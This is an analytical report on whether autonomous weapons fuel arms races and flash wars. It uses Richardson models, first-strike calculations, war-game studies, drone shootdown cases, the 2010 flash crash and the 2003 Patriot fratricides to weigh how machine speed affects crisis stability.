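| 1 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 3.2 | 6.5 |
| 10 | 4.3 | 17.2 |
| 20 | 4.9 | 63.9 |

After one year, the two cases look almost the same. Even the stable case grows by more than 10% a year until about the sixth year, because it starts from nothing. Autonomous weapons are at that early stage in most countries, so rapid growth in drone budgets is to be expected whether or not a race is coming. It will be stronger evidence of a race if it continues in the 2030s, after armies have built their first stockpiles.

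The model also shows how much each cause contributes. If neither state reacted to the other, so that *k* and *l* were zero, each would still build 2 units because of its grievance. In the stable example, reaction adds the other 3. A war elsewhere might convince both governments that drones are worth having. Richardson used grievance to mean political hostility, but this belief can be included in the same terms because it does not depend on the rival's stock. If it raises *g* and *h* from 1 to 2, both sides settle at 10 units instead of 5, even though neither has become more sensitive to the other.

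Horowitz's distinction between fielding weapons and racing fits this framework well. He expects the outcome to depend mostly on politics, through *g* and *h* and through how threatening each state finds the other's purchases. Altmann and Sauer in effect argue that autonomous weapons raise *k* and *l* for any pair of well-armed rivals, because being slower is so dangerous. If they are right, even a modest increase could turn a stable build-up into a runaway one. With *a* and *b* at 0.5, the build-up is stable when *k* and *l* are 0.49 and runs away when they are 0.51.

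Politics can still decide the outcome when reactions are strong. If *k* and *l* stay at 0.6 but both states feel goodwill instead of grievance, with *g* and *h* at −1, each stock changes at a rate of 0.1*x* − 1. The states disarm if both start with fewer than 10 units and race if both start with more than 10. Friendly governments that already have large arsenals could therefore end up worse off than equally friendly ones that have few weapons.

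Richardson described his equations as showing what people would do if they did not stop to think. A government may change its reactions after an election, run out of money, or build a countermeasure instead of more of the same weapon. The equations fitted the spending of the European alliances before 1914 very well, but those data covered only a handful of years. To estimate *k* and *l* for autonomous weapons, researchers would need yearly counts of those weapons, which governments do not publish.

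The failure of the American package offers a rough test of whether China is reacting to American drones. If Congress gives DAWG $3 billion instead of $54 billion and Chinese programmes continue unchanged, China is probably not reacting strongly. If they slow down, American plans influence China more than they now seem to. The test is rough because Chinese planners may respond to what the Pentagon wants as well as to what it gets, and because they cannot quickly cancel shipyard contracts.

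### Whether arms races lead to war

Wallace wrote his definition to find out whether arms races make war more likely. He examined 99 serious disputes between major powers from 1816 to 1965. An arms race had preceded 28 of them, and 23 of those (82%) escalated to war. Of the 71 disputes without an arms race, 3 (4%) did.

Other researchers soon found problems with those results. Wallace had counted each pair of enemies in the world wars separately, so two wars supplied a large part of his evidence. His measure also multiplied the two states' growth rates, so a very fast build-up by one side could count as a race even if the other was doing little.

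Paul Diehl corrected for both problems in 1983. He combined the pairs that belonged to the same war, and counted a build-up as mutual only if both states had raised their spending by an average of at least 8% a year for three years. That left 86 disputes. War followed 3 of the 12 disputes that came after a mutual build-up (25%) and 10 of the other 74 (14%). The difference is small and rests on so few cases that one war fewer would have reduced the 25% to 17%. Ten of the 13 wars had no mutual build-up before them.

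Later work partly revived Wallace's conclusion. Susan Sample found that mutual build-ups made disputes more likely to escalate, but that the link was much weaker after 1945, perhaps because nuclear weapons made governments more careful. All these studies looked only at disputes that had occurred, so their data would not include cases in which an arms race deterred a state from starting one.

In 2005, Douglas Gibler, Toby Rider and Marc Hutchison followed pairs of rival states whether or not they were in a dispute. They found that arms races made both disputes and wars more likely, which counts against the idea that building up arms usually deters conflict. Katzke and Futerman (2024) cite the study in *The Manhattan Trap*, in an argument about races for extremely powerful AI. They suggest that such a race could lead to conflict if a state that cannot keep up attacks its rival's programme before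 it is complete.

Existing rivalry explains part of the connection between arms races and war. Hostile states are more likely to arm and more likely to fight, so the two would often occur together even if neither caused the other. Rider, Diehl and Michael Findley accounted for this in 2011 and found that arms races went with a higher risk of war mainly in the middle or later years of a long rivalry. Arms races between new rivals were much less dangerous.

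This supports Horowitz's emphasis on politics, but it is not very reassuring about the states that matter most here. The United States and China have been at odds over Taiwan since 1950, and India and Pakistan have been enemies since 1947. A race in autonomous weapons between either pair would occur in the kind of relationship where arms races have been most dangerous. The studies measured total military spending or the number of soldiers, so they cannot show whether drones would have the same effect as battleships or tanks. They are also little help in assessing a race that does not change those totals.

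### Cutting corners without an arms race

Scharre rejected the term "arms race" but still thought the competition was dangerous. He preferred to call it a security dilemma, and pointed out that two states can both end up worse off without spending much more. In the First World War, Germany became interested in poison gas partly because it feared French work on it. Both armies suffered, and neither gained a significant advantage. Scharre feared that a competition in speed could similarly leave both sides with less control over their own forces.

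He was also worried about testing. Four crashes during the development of the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like a plane, killed 30 American service members. Under schedule pressure, the programme had carried out only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous pattern of airflow around the rotors. That airflow caused a crash in April 2000 that killed 19 people. The programme's manager later admitted that meeting a funding deadline had mattered more than finishing the tests.

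Scharre argues that armed forces already skip tests for ordinary bureaucratic reasons and accept fatal accidents as part of their work, even without the belief in a race that he had warned about in 2019. The makers of the Osprey aircraft, for example, were not racing against a foreign rival. These habits are more dangerous with software because a faulty targeting program could fire on another country's ship, while a faulty rotor usually endangers the people on board. He therefore advised American officials to stop talking about an AI arms race, whether or not one existed.

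The Pentagon can rush parts of a weapons program even when the program as a whole is slow. Scharre's example is the F-35 fighter, which took 25 years to go from first concept to first deployment but went into production before its first test flight. Replicator had some of the same trouble. The Pentagon hurried to buy particular drones, found that many were not ready, and then took too long to field the rest.

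DAWG is trying to avoid those mistakes by testing software with companies before buying in bulk. But members of Congress already doubt the rules can keep up. Senator Joni Ernst told a hearing in May 2026 that the Pentagon was combining AI targeting with autonomous munitions at a pace its directive on autonomous weapons "was not designed to contemplate", according to The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War*. Defense One argued that nobody could exercise the human judgement the directive requires over each of thousands of drones at once. It also argued that the Pentagon was paying for swarms before deciding how they should fight.

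## How machine speed changes the time and incentives in a crisis

A swarm with too many drones for anyone to supervise individually might finish a battle in minutes. A president may still have longer to think, because a crisis unfolds on three different timescales.

| Clock | What it measures | Usual length | What sets the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement | Time from detecting a target to hitting it | Seconds | Sensors, software and a short flight to the target |
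| Campaign | Time needed to cripple the other side's forces | Hours to weeks | Numbers of weapons, distance and supplies |
| Political decision | Time leaders take to find out what has happened and choose a response | Hours to days | Reports, advice, and talks with allies and the rival |

Autonomy directly shortens only individual engagements. The danger to peace depends on how much this in turn speeds up the wider campaign and political decisions.

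### From the battle to the cabinet room

Faster reactions alone barely shorten a campaign. A missile flying just below the speed of sound would cross a 150-kilometre-wide strait between two rivals in about nine minutes, and an attack drone flying at 185 kilometres an hour would take about 49. Removing a ten-second wait for an operator's approval would shorten the missile attack by about 2% and the drone attack by 0.3%.

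Autonomy saves far more time by removing the queue for operators. If 50 operators each steer one drone at a time, 1,000 drones must cross in 20 waves, which takes more than 16 hours. Autonomous drones flying at the same speed can all cross at once, so the defender may suffer in under an hour losses that would otherwise have taken most of a day. Scharre made a related point to Rodriguez. Armies have platoons and companies because an officer cannot give separate orders to 10,000 soldiers, but software might coordinate 10,000 drones directly.

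A campaign that short leaves little time for political decisions. Altmann and Sauer expect people to keep only those decisions where a few seconds' delay in communication, or a few minutes' thought, would not lead to defeat. A cabinet can hardly meet in a few minutes, so a government can either act before it knows what has happened or let commanders and their software respond under rules it wrote earlier. With such rules, leaders do not have to rush during the crisis, but they have in effect made the political decision months beforehand, without knowing what the crisis would be about.

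### Competition in speed

In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, Scharre compares a competition in speed to the evolution of predators and prey. Faster cheetahs catch the slower gazelles, so the surviving gazelles are faster too, and neither species gains a lasting advantage. Two navies could compete in the same way. Suppose both give an officer 60 seconds to check each target. One cuts this to 30 seconds, the other to 15, and they continue until nobody checks targets at all. By then, neither navy has gained an advantage over the other, and both hit more fishing boats by mistake than they did before.

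Robert Work worried that a rival's machines might win because they made faster decisions, "even if they're bad" ones. To see how this could happen, suppose two machines take turns firing until one scores a hit. The faster machine always fires first and hits with 80% of its shots, while the slower one hits with 95%. The faster machine wins about 81% of these duels. Before a war has begun, though, the same machine would be dangerous to its owner because one of its mistakes could start the fighting. An armed force that designs its weapons to win such duels may therefore have weapons that are unsuitable for a crisis.

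Scharre also sees pressure in the other direction, since commanders want control over their own forces. In the same interview, published by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he said it might take several decades for the pace of war to reach or exceed human limits. Machines now control only small areas of combat, such as a ship's last defence against missiles. He imagines that area growing until swarms fight along a whole front and people direct them like a coach on the sideline. The Pentagon's recent plans for swarms suggest that parts of this could come sooner, if the software works.

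### The fear of losing before one can respond

A simple calculation shows how speed could tempt a government to strike first. Suppose two governments must each either strike or wait. If both wait, neither loses anything. If only one strikes, it loses *a*, which includes its losses in the war that follows, and the other loses *b*. If both strike, each loses *c*.

Let *p* be the chance that the rival is about to attack. Striking then has an expected cost of *pc* + (1 − *p*)*a*, and waiting has an expected cost of *pb*. Striking is cheaper when

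*p* > *a* / (*a* + *b* − *c*)

The right side is the threshold, meaning how sure a government must be of an attack before it does better to strike first.

| Situation | *a* | *b* | *c* | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slower weapons | 40 | 100 | 70 | 57% |
| Speed makes it worse to be hit while waiting | 40 | 200 | 70 | 24% |
| Speed makes war worse whoever strikes first | 40 | 200 | 170 | 57% |
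| As in the second row, but the attacker doubts its own weapons | 80 | 200 | 70 | 38% |
| Forces survive so well that *b* = *c* | 40 | 70 | 70 | 100% |

Speed does not always lower the threshold. In the third row, machine speed makes war equally worse for a government that strikes and one that waits, so the threshold stays at 57%. Speed is destabilising when it widens the gap between *b* and *c*, the amount a government loses by waiting if an attack is really coming. In the last row there is no gap, so even a government nearly certain of an attack does better to wait.

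A lower threshold also makes fear spread more easily between rivals. Suppose each government first puts the chance of attack at 20%, then adds five points whenever it sees the other side take a precaution, such as moving drones out of storage. Its estimate would pass a threshold of 24% after one precaution, but would take eight to pass 57%. A government whose forces are secure is still in danger if its rival's are not, because the rival may attack out of fear. A state may therefore benefit if its rival's missiles are hard to destroy.

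The model leaves out the political dispute behind the crisis. It assumes that a government loses nothing while peace holds, but a government may be losing the dispute peacefully, for example because its rival is slowly taking over an island. If that loss is 20, the 57% threshold falls to 40% without any change in the weapons. The model also allows only one decision between two extremes. Real governments can scatter their ships, telephone the rival, or wait an hour and think again. No leader knows *a*, *b* and *c*, either. The calculation can show the direction in which speed changes a government's incentives, but not how likely war is.

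### Automated systems reacting to each other

A war could also begin without either government deciding to strike. *Flash Wars*, an article from the European Council on Foreign Relations, describes the chain reaction behind a flash war, in which one automated system responds to another, a third responds to that, and so on.

Such a reaction does not require either side's software to be especially aggressive. Suppose one navy's software launches 1.3 drones for every new enemy drone it detects, and the other's launches 0.9. Each full round, in which both sides respond once, multiplies the number of launches by 1.3 × 0.9, or 1.17. An initial launch of 10 drones leads to a launch of 48 ten rounds later, which takes a little over three minutes if each round lasts 20 seconds. If the second navy's figure were 0.7 instead of 0.9, the product would be 0.91 and the exchange would die out. Neither navy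 can tell which case it is in, because it does not know the other's rule. Since each navy chose its own rule but neither chose the combined effect, this would be inadvertent escalation, a rise in violence that follows from deliberate acts whose effect on the other side nobody foresaw.

The exchange would stop when the launchers within range were empty. A flash war without human involvement is therefore limited to the automated forces already in position. It can grow only if people send more forces or if other automated systems join in.

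CNAS's *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016) describes another danger. People in the same situation tend to make different mistakes, but a fleet of autonomous weapons running the same software could fail in the same way at once. Suppose 1,000 operators each have a 1% chance of mistaking a harmless flash for an attack and firing. On average, ten will fire. If 1,000 copies of one program share the same 1% chance, then 99 times out of 100 none fires, and the other time they all do. The average number of mistaken shots is the same, but a rival might accept ten scattered shots as errors, while a thousand at once would look like an attack.

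### The flash crash of 2010

Scharre's main example of machines reacting to each other comes from the stock market. On May 6, 2010, a fund manager used a program to sell a large number of E-Minis, futures contracts whose price follows a leading index of American shares. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

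High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within milliseconds, bought the contracts for about nine minutes and then began selling them quickly. This raised the trading volume, so the fund's program also sold faster. With too few ordinary buyers left, the high-frequency traders passed contracts back and forth among themselves. In effect, the program's rule treated heavy trading as a sign that the market could absorb more sales, when much of the trading was computers reselling contracts they had bought moments earlier.

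The fund's program sold about 35,000 contracts between 2:32 and 2:45 in the afternoon, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. Together, all the sellers who were trying to reduce their holdings rather than profit from quick trades sold a net 80,000 or so, 13 times as many as in the same minutes of the previous three days. Buyers trying to increase their holdings took only about 50,000. At 2:45:28 the exchange's computers automatically stopped E-Mini trading for five seconds, during which traders could enter or cancel orders but not complete them. The halt came exactly when the price reached its low for the day, according to IFM (2011), a study from a financial-markets institute. Those five seconds were enough to break the loop. Buyers returned and the price began to recover, even though no one had corrected the fund's program, which had helped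 to start the loop and kept selling until 2:51.

FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that an advisory committee to the regulators thought the five-second trading halt had worked well, but feared it could be too short if major news broke. Scharre wrote in Foreign Policy (2018) that "battlefields lack these fail-safes", so rival states would have to agree on any pause themselves.

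A pause is also likely to achieve less in a war than in a market. The companies were worth about as much at 2:46 as they had been at 2:30, so buyers had a reason to return once the selling slowed. The exchanges also cancelled many of the most extreme trades in individual shares. In a war, the sinking of a ship can't be reversed, and the side that is winning a battle may not want to stop. Exchanges also get a lot of practice. Altmann and Sauer wrote in 2017 that small crashes and interventions occurred daily. The swarms of two rival powers, however, may never have met before a crisis.

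The comparison with stock trading makes war look too dangerous in one respect. Many trading firms' computers stopped trading when prices began to move strangely, which removed buyers and made the crash in individual shares worse. Weapons that hold their fire when something looks strange have the opposite effect, because fighting continues only if someone keeps shooting. One side can therefore program its weapons to do this without waiting for the other to agree, though it may lose some of them if the attack is real.

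### Forces that outrun their orders

Once fighting has started, leaders who want to stop it may be unable to do so in time. Scharre describes this as a problem of command, in which armed forces act faster than their own political leaders can decide. To halt a swarm, leaders have to learn what it is doing, understand why, choose to stop it and send the order. If this takes 12 minutes and the swarm attacks every 20 seconds, it makes 36 more attacks in the meantime. A faster radio link that saved two minutes would prevent only six of them.

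Understanding what is going wrong may take the most time. CNAS uses the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania as an example. Within 13 seconds, the pumps that cooled the reactor had stopped, the reactor had shut itself down, and a valve that should have closed had stuck open. The operators took eight minutes to discover that another valve was wrongly closed, and two hours and 20 minutes to find the one that was stuck open. The control room had about 2,000 alarms, and some of the indicators were wrong. Nobody died, partly because a damaged reactor heats up slowly enough for people to keep trying things, but a battle between swarms may end before anyone can find the fault.

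The delay can also spoil an attempt to make peace. If a government offers a ceasefire and its drones attack another 36 times, the rival has good reason to think the offer is a trick. The submersibles in Leys's story caused this problem because they were out of contact, but a fast enough swarm could cause it even with every radio working. Engineers could make drones stop after, say, two minutes unless a commander tells them to continue. The enemy could then stop the whole swarm by jamming that message, so a navy that expects heavy jamming may refuse the safeguard.

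### Hurried judgement

Drawing on the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, Horowitz argues that the speed of war makes leaders more likely to rely on quick, intuitive judgement (System 1) instead of slower, more deliberate reasoning (System 2). Hypersonic missiles could do this too, but he thinks AI adds another risk, because leaders who are short of time may also be overconfident in an algorithm and rely on its output instead of their own judgement. For example, a president with three minutes to respond to a system's estimate of a 90% chance of attack would have little time to check how the system produced that figure.

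Speed could therefore affect political decisions even without autonomous weapons. Price, Walker and Wiley (2018), three American officers, open an article with a short story about a flash war in which neither side uses fully autonomous weapons. The US and Chinese leaders then authorise a limited nuclear exchange. The story is not evidence of how likely such a war is, but it shows how people could make the decision to use nuclear weapons themselves. Ruhl (2022), in *Risks from autonomous weapon systems and military AI*, also counts early-warning and decision-support systems, which do not fire weapons, among the military uses of AI that could make a war between great powers more likely.

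Time pressure does not always lead to an attack. A leader with no time to understand a report may do nothing, which is the right response to a false alarm. Much then depends on whether forces need an order to fire. If they do, the leader's confusion delays a war, but forces that already have permission to respond can start one while the leader is still undecided.

### Weapon speed and decision speed

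Most of a war still happens at the speed of ships, aircraft and trucks, which is the main objection to the fear of flash wars. China would need hours to carry troops across the Taiwan Strait, and much longer to assemble and supply them. Faster weapons also don't necessarily force leaders to decide faster. If a swarm sinks ten ships in a minute, the ships are lost whether the president responds in five minutes or five days. As long as enough other forces survive, retaliating a week later may hurt the attacker just as much. A government in that position gains little by responding quickly and may learn a lot by waiting.

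Flash wars are therefore most plausible where making decisions takes longer than reaching the target. That is true of drones already close together, and of lasers and radio jamming, which act at the speed of light. ECFR singles out cyberspace, where no physical distance slows an attack. Even there, the damage often takes longer than the attack, and a company or ministry may be able to restore its computers from backups before the loss becomes critical.

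This objection is convincing against the idea that a whole war could be over before leaders wake up, but it is weaker against the possibility that a fast local clash misleads them about the rival's intentions. Suppose a government thinks there is a 5% chance that its rival has planned an attack for today. A planned attack would begin with a drone clash 80% of the time, and drones clash by accident on 4% of days without a planned attack. Out of 1,000 such days, 50 would have planned attacks, 40 of them beginning with a clash, and the other 950 would have 38 accidental clashes. So after a clash, the chance that the rival planned it is 40 out of 78, or about 51%.

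In the first-strike calculation, 51% was below the 57% threshold for justifying an attack with slower weapons, but well above the 24% threshold that resulted from greater speed. Even if the clash had lasted only 90 seconds and left both governments all day to think, it could still have brought them much closer to war.

A clash is less alarming if accidental clashes are common. If drones clash by accident on 20% of tense days, the chance of a planned attack after a clash falls to 17%, which is below both thresholds. Governments that have seen many harmless malfunctions may stay calmer and find it easier to use the excuse Leys describes, that a malfunction caused the clash. But a rival planning an attack could pass off its first shots as another malfunction.

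### Using speed to gain time

Horowitz notes that an algorithm able to recognise a missile launch sooner would also give leaders more time to deliberate. If a missile's flight lasts nine minutes, analysts need four minutes to identify it, and their report takes two minutes to reach a minister, the minister has three minutes left. If software identifies the missile in 30 seconds, the minister has six and a half.

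The extra time helps most if the government uses it to check the warning. In the fast case of the calculation, where *a* is 40, *b* is 200 and *c* is 70, a warning might put the chance of attack at 30%. Striking at once then has an expected loss of 49 and waiting passively has one of 60, so the government strikes. But if it can first check the warning with a separate set of sensors, it can fight only if the attack is real. If responding late means a loss of 90 instead of 70, checking has an expected loss of 27 (30% of 90). Checking remains the best choice until the loss from a late response exceeds about 163. Faster weapons increase that loss by doing more damage while the government checks, and faster sensors reduce it by shortening the check.

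Scharre told Rodriguez that better surveillance could also make surprise attacks harder to prepare. American intelligence and satellite pictures revealed Russia's preparations before it invaded Ukraine in 2022, and Washington shared what it knew with its allies, which gave governments weeks of warning. The warning did not stop the invasion, because Russia was willing to attack without surprise. But such warning could calm a crisis in which neither side wants a war and each fears the other is about to start one.

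Nobody can fully test the sensors and software on a surprise attack, the event for which they most need to be right. Scharre points out that engineers have no good training data for one. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a system called VRYAN to estimate how likely a surprise attack was, using signs such as the amount of blood in American blood banks and the whereabouts of American leaders. The KGB judged its agents by the reports they sent, so they sent many. Much of the information was worthless, and a faster computer would only have processed it sooner.

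Better sensors can also help an attacker. A satellite that shows a government that its rival's launchers are not preparing to fire also shows where they are. If the rival fears that the government will use their positions to destroy them, it has more to lose by waiting and becomes more willing to strike first. The rival can reduce the danger by moving or hiding the launchers, but this makes it harder for the government to see that they are not preparing to fire.

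## What war games, real crises and tests of AI models show

Calculations about first strikes and chain reactions depend on numbers that nobody has measured, such as how often two rivals' drones would clash by accident. No two major powers have yet fought each other with large autonomous forces. Researchers have therefore run war games with officers and officials, studied real incidents, and had AI models play national leaders. Most of the human and historical evidence concerns remotely piloted aircraft. It shows how governments react when they lose a machine, but reveals much less about what happens when machines choose their own targets.

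### War games about fast machines

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), a RAND report by Yuna Wong and colleagues, describes the war game most relevant to the dispute. In the scenario, China dominated its region while the United States, Japan and South Korea tried to balance against it. All sides had autonomous systems. Wong explained in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020) that the team wanted to know whether decisions made at machine speed could cause a conflict to escalate just as fast.

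Players could choose how much autonomy to give their forces, and they used the settings to signal resolve. This resembles the automated threat that Sacks analysed, in which a government shows that a response no longer depends on its willingness to act. But removing the need for approval also removes the person who could stop a mistake. In the game, the speed of the autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation. Wong said that the machines escalated in ways the humans did not expect and could not manage.

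The fighting in the game grew until people died, and the first deaths "really raised the temperature". Her team had wondered whether robots might just destroy each other while nobody cared. The game also suggested that crewed forces may deter better than uncrewed ones, but that an ally may not see a switch to uncrewed forces as a weaker commitment. The finding about allies slightly eases Leys's worry about robot sentries in South Korea.

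The game gives Altmann and Sauer's argument only weak support. RAND did not compare it with a matching game with slower weapons, so it cannot show that speed made the outcome worse. People also had to decide what each imaginary autonomous weapon did, so the result partly reflects what they already believed about such weapons. RAND called the study exploratory.

CSIS complained that earlier games about AI had offered perspective without testing anything, and in early 2023 it ran two exercises designed as an experiment. The 29 players, all with at least ten years in national security, acted for an imaginary Green State. Its ally had a maritime dispute with Purple State, a nuclear-armed rival. The players did not know that the organisers had scripted Purple to escalate each round. After an opening crisis, Purple fired missiles at the ally's bases and killed four Green advisers. It then attacked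 Green's own satellites, radars and airfields.

CSIS randomly divided the players into two groups. One received an estimate of how far Purple had built AI into its forces and decision-making, while the other knew only that Purple had AI. In the opening crisis, the two groups' responses did not differ significantly in force. The uninformed group may have preferred responses of moderate severity, which made up 60% of its choices against 36% of the informed group's, apparently because its players wanted to probe their rival. After Purple attacked Green itself, the difference in force was significant. The uninformed players chose a stronger conventional response, reasoning that they had to escalate to end the fighting.

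The CSIS exercise was too small and too narrow to support its conclusion that AI is as likely to stabilise a crisis as to destabilise it. If 30% of officials informed about a rival's AI and 60% of uninformed ones would really escalate, an experiment with about 15 people in each group would miss that difference more than half the time. The exercise also varied only what players knew about the rival's AI. Purple followed a script, so no machine reacted to another, and the effect of weapons' speed was not tested.

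The players' behaviour still gives some support to Horowitz's more reassuring view. They assumed that people were in charge on both sides, and they looked for ways to talk and slow events down. The last round fits his more worrying point about uncertainty, since officials who could not judge the other side's software attacked harder once the shooting had begun.

Neither game tested whether autonomous weapons deter an attack. The Atlantic Council's *Aquatic Tiger* (2026) came closer, using a war game to examine how long-range submarine drones could help the United States deter or counter a Chinese move against Taiwan. The drones proved useful but not decisive. Even a better result would not have settled the main uncertainty, whether the drones would deter China, because the players were not the leaders who would make the decision in Beijing.

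### Losing a drone and losing a crew

Much better evidence supports the idea that governments react more calmly to the loss of a machine than to the loss of a crew. In *Wargame of Drones*, Lin-Greenberg (2022) gave the same crisis to 28 players in seven teams. Most were serving or former members of the US armed forces. In the scenario, a fictional country called Katunia shoots down an American reconnaissance aircraft over an American ally's territory. Four teams learned that the aircraft was a Predator drone. The other three learned that it was a crewed MC-12 and that all four people on board had died. Each team had 30 minutes to write a response for a senior commander.

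All three teams that lost a crew recommended military strikes, and none of the four that lost a drone did. Seven games is a small number, but the pattern is unlikely to be luck. If the type of aircraft made no difference and three of the seven teams happened to favour strikes, the probability that all three would be in the crewed group is 1 in 35.

The teams' discussions differed as much as their plans. An officer whose team had lost a drone joked, "Where do you bury the survivors?", while an army colonel on one of the other teams said, "The gloves are off." Three of the four drone teams still worried about looking weak, and one planned to send fighters with future drone flights and threatened to use force if Katunia shot down another. The drone teams might not have stayed so restrained after a second or third shootdown.

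A survey of 158 American officers gave similar results. They chose from five responses, ranging from no action to an airstrike on the missile site, and on average preferred milder ones when the lost aircraft was a drone. They wanted a stronger response to the loss of a crewed aircraft even if its pilot had been rescued, so deaths don't fully explain the difference. The difference in price might also matter, since an MC-12 costs $17 million and a Predator a little over $4 million. But the teams that lost the MC-12 talked about the crew and never mentioned the price.

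Another of Lin-Greenberg's war games supported the concern that leaders may be more willing to shoot down a drone if they expect no retaliation. Boston University's *The Remote Revolution* describes a talk in which he, like Leys, expected clashes to become more frequent but generally less intense. His 2025 book says that drones "create new rungs on the escalation ladder", according to MIT's *How drones are altering contemporary warfare*. Drones therefore give a government more ways to respond without going to war, but also more ways to start escalating.

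These experiments only partly address autonomous weapons. They varied what a country had lost, but the drone was unarmed and controlled by a pilot, so no team had to respond to a machine that had fired first. If a rival's autonomous drone killed a crew by mistake, the country that lost the crew would be in the same position as the three teams that wanted strikes, even if the attacker had little at stake.

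### Real shootdowns

On June 20, 2019, Iran shot down a US Navy Global Hawk, a large surveillance drone that cost $130 million. Tensions were already high because the United States had left the agreement limiting Iran's nuclear programme. The United States responded with a cyberattack. The World's *Ladder theory part I* (2022) concludes that the incident could have started a wider war but did not because the aircraft was a drone. President Trump made a similar point, saying "We had nobody in the drone" and that a crew would have made a big difference.

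Trump also said he had called off airstrikes ten minutes before they were due, after hearing that about 150 people might die. The loss of a drone with no one aboard therefore almost led to an attack, and the expected Iranian deaths mattered to his decision, as did the absence of American deaths.

Two incidents in 2015 provide a closer comparison because both involved Turkey and Russia. In October, Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed into its airspace, and Russia publicly ignored it. About a month later, in November, Turkey shot down a Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. A government can disown a drone much more easily than a pilot whose death is on the news.

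Deaths do not always lead to retaliation, though. When North Korea shot down an American reconnaissance plane in 1969, killing 31 people, the United States sent a large force to the area, but President Nixon did not order a strike. Together, the incidents support the view that uncrewed aircraft can make a confrontation less dangerous. They provide little evidence about the kind of autonomy in dispute, because a Global Hawk can follow a planned route without anyone steering, but it carries no weapons and does not choose targets.

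### India and Pakistan in May 2025

The conflict between India and Pakistan in May 2025 was a harder test, because two nuclear-armed neighbours used drones against each other in large numbers. In April gunmen had killed 26 people, most of them tourists, in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement, and on May 7 struck sites in Pakistan and Pakistani-administered Kashmir. Over the following days India sent Israeli-made Harop loitering munitions against Pakistani air defences. It said that Pakistan had sent 300 to 400 drones to 36 places in a single night. On May 10 the two countries attacked each other's air bases and other military sites, and a ceasefire took effect the same day.

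The drones gave each government a way to escalate beyond shelling the border without sending pilots across it. Within three days, the two sides had moved on to missile attacks on air bases. The drones may have delayed those attacks, but they may also have kept the fighting going and helped each side find the other's air defences. This crisis alone cannot show whether drones had a calming effect, because nobody can observe the same crisis without them.

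Autonomy seems to have mattered little in the crisis. A Harop usually sends pictures to an operator, who can call off the attack, although it can also home in on radar signals by itself. Many of the other drones were simple machines that were flown by remote control or followed preset routes. Governments' decisions and missile strikes determined how fast the crisis moved, and American and other diplomats had days to telephone the leaders.

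Kempkey and colleagues list India and Pakistan among today's high-risk cases, partly because the two now have great-power patrons on opposite sides for the first time. They think having hours to decide helped Cold War leaders keep smaller wars from drawing the superpowers into fighting each other, and they fear that AI will shorten that time. The 2025 crisis between India and Pakistan shows that having time to decide is valuable, but it does not show autonomous weapons reducing that time.

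### Autonomy in the war in Ukraine

Ukraine is the main source of evidence about autonomy in combat, though people have piloted most of the attack drones at the front. When software takes over, it is often for the last few hundred metres, after a pilot has picked the target. Such a drone is semi-autonomous under the Pentagon's definition. Drones that search for and select their own targets, as Russia's V2U reportedly does, have been less common. Claims that autonomous weapons cause casualties every day therefore depend partly on whether one counts drones that lock on to a target a person has chosen.

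Even this limited autonomy gives a large advantage. Kateryna Bondar, an analyst at CSIS, reported in 2025 that it had raised the share of drones reaching their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%, mainly because jamming no longer stopped them. At the midpoints of those ranges, the average number of drones an army needs for each hit falls from almost seven to fewer than two.

An earlier pair of war games, reported in *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence* (Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues, 2020), supported the same conclusion. Players fought company-sized battles between American and Russian forces, under rules that allowed for jamming. Remotely operated vehicles had weaknesses that the enemy could easily exploit and that fully autonomous and crewed vehicles did not share. Players often used the robotic vehicles as bait, which shows how freely commanders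 may risk machines.

These findings support Altmann and Sauer's view that remotely controlled weapons are an unstable step towards autonomous ones. But jamming does not force an army to give up human control. Both sides in Ukraine also fly drones that trail a thin fibre-optic cable, which cannot be jammed and lets the pilot keep control until impact.

After more than four and a half years of war, there is no well-documented case of Russian and Ukrainian autonomous weapons setting each other off in a chain reaction. This is only mildly reassuring, because most of the drones attack vehicles, buildings or people and do not respond to other drones. Interceptor drones do, but an attack drone about to be hit does not trigger the launch of more attack drones. An accidental shot also changes little between armies that are already shooting at each other.

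Drones that cross from the war in Ukraine into NATO countries are better evidence of how a new war might start. In September 2025 about 20 Russian drones entered Poland, and NATO aircraft shot some of them down. Russia said it had not meant to attack Poland, while Polish leaders called the flights deliberate. The allies consulted, strengthened their air defences and took no further action. As in Leys's story of the Turkish jet, doubt about the cause made it easier for governments to hold back. But these drones, too, were apparently flying preset routes, and they killed nobody.

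### The Patriot accidents

Automation killed the wrong people during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The Patriot is an American air defence system that can engage targets automatically or with an operator's approval. On March 23 a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet, killing its two crew. On April 2 another battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot. The system had misclassified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars and the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile.

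Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, describe the accidents as a cascade of human and machine failures. An automated aid made an error in units that normally relied on the automatic settings. By Scharre's account, the crew approved the shot at the Tornado, so the first accident happened with a human in the loop. In the second, humans were on the loop. Officers ordered the launchers to be made ready without realising that the system was in automatic mode, and it fired.

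Such errors can be extremely rare and still happen. The Defense Science Board noted that coalition aircraft had flown 41,000 missions in an area with about 60 Patriot units, which gave the system millions of chances to make a mistake. If it misjudges one encounter in a million, it will make three mistakes, on average, in three million encounters. A test programme with 10,000 encounters would have a 99% chance of finding no mistakes.

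The Patriot had been in service for almost 20 years when it shot down a British aircraft, which is a serious problem for the view that cautious armed forces will find a weapon's faults before they field it. The consequences stayed limited because Britain had no reason to think the United States had attacked on purpose. If the aircraft had belonged to a rival during a crisis, the rival's government would have had to guess whether the attack was deliberate.

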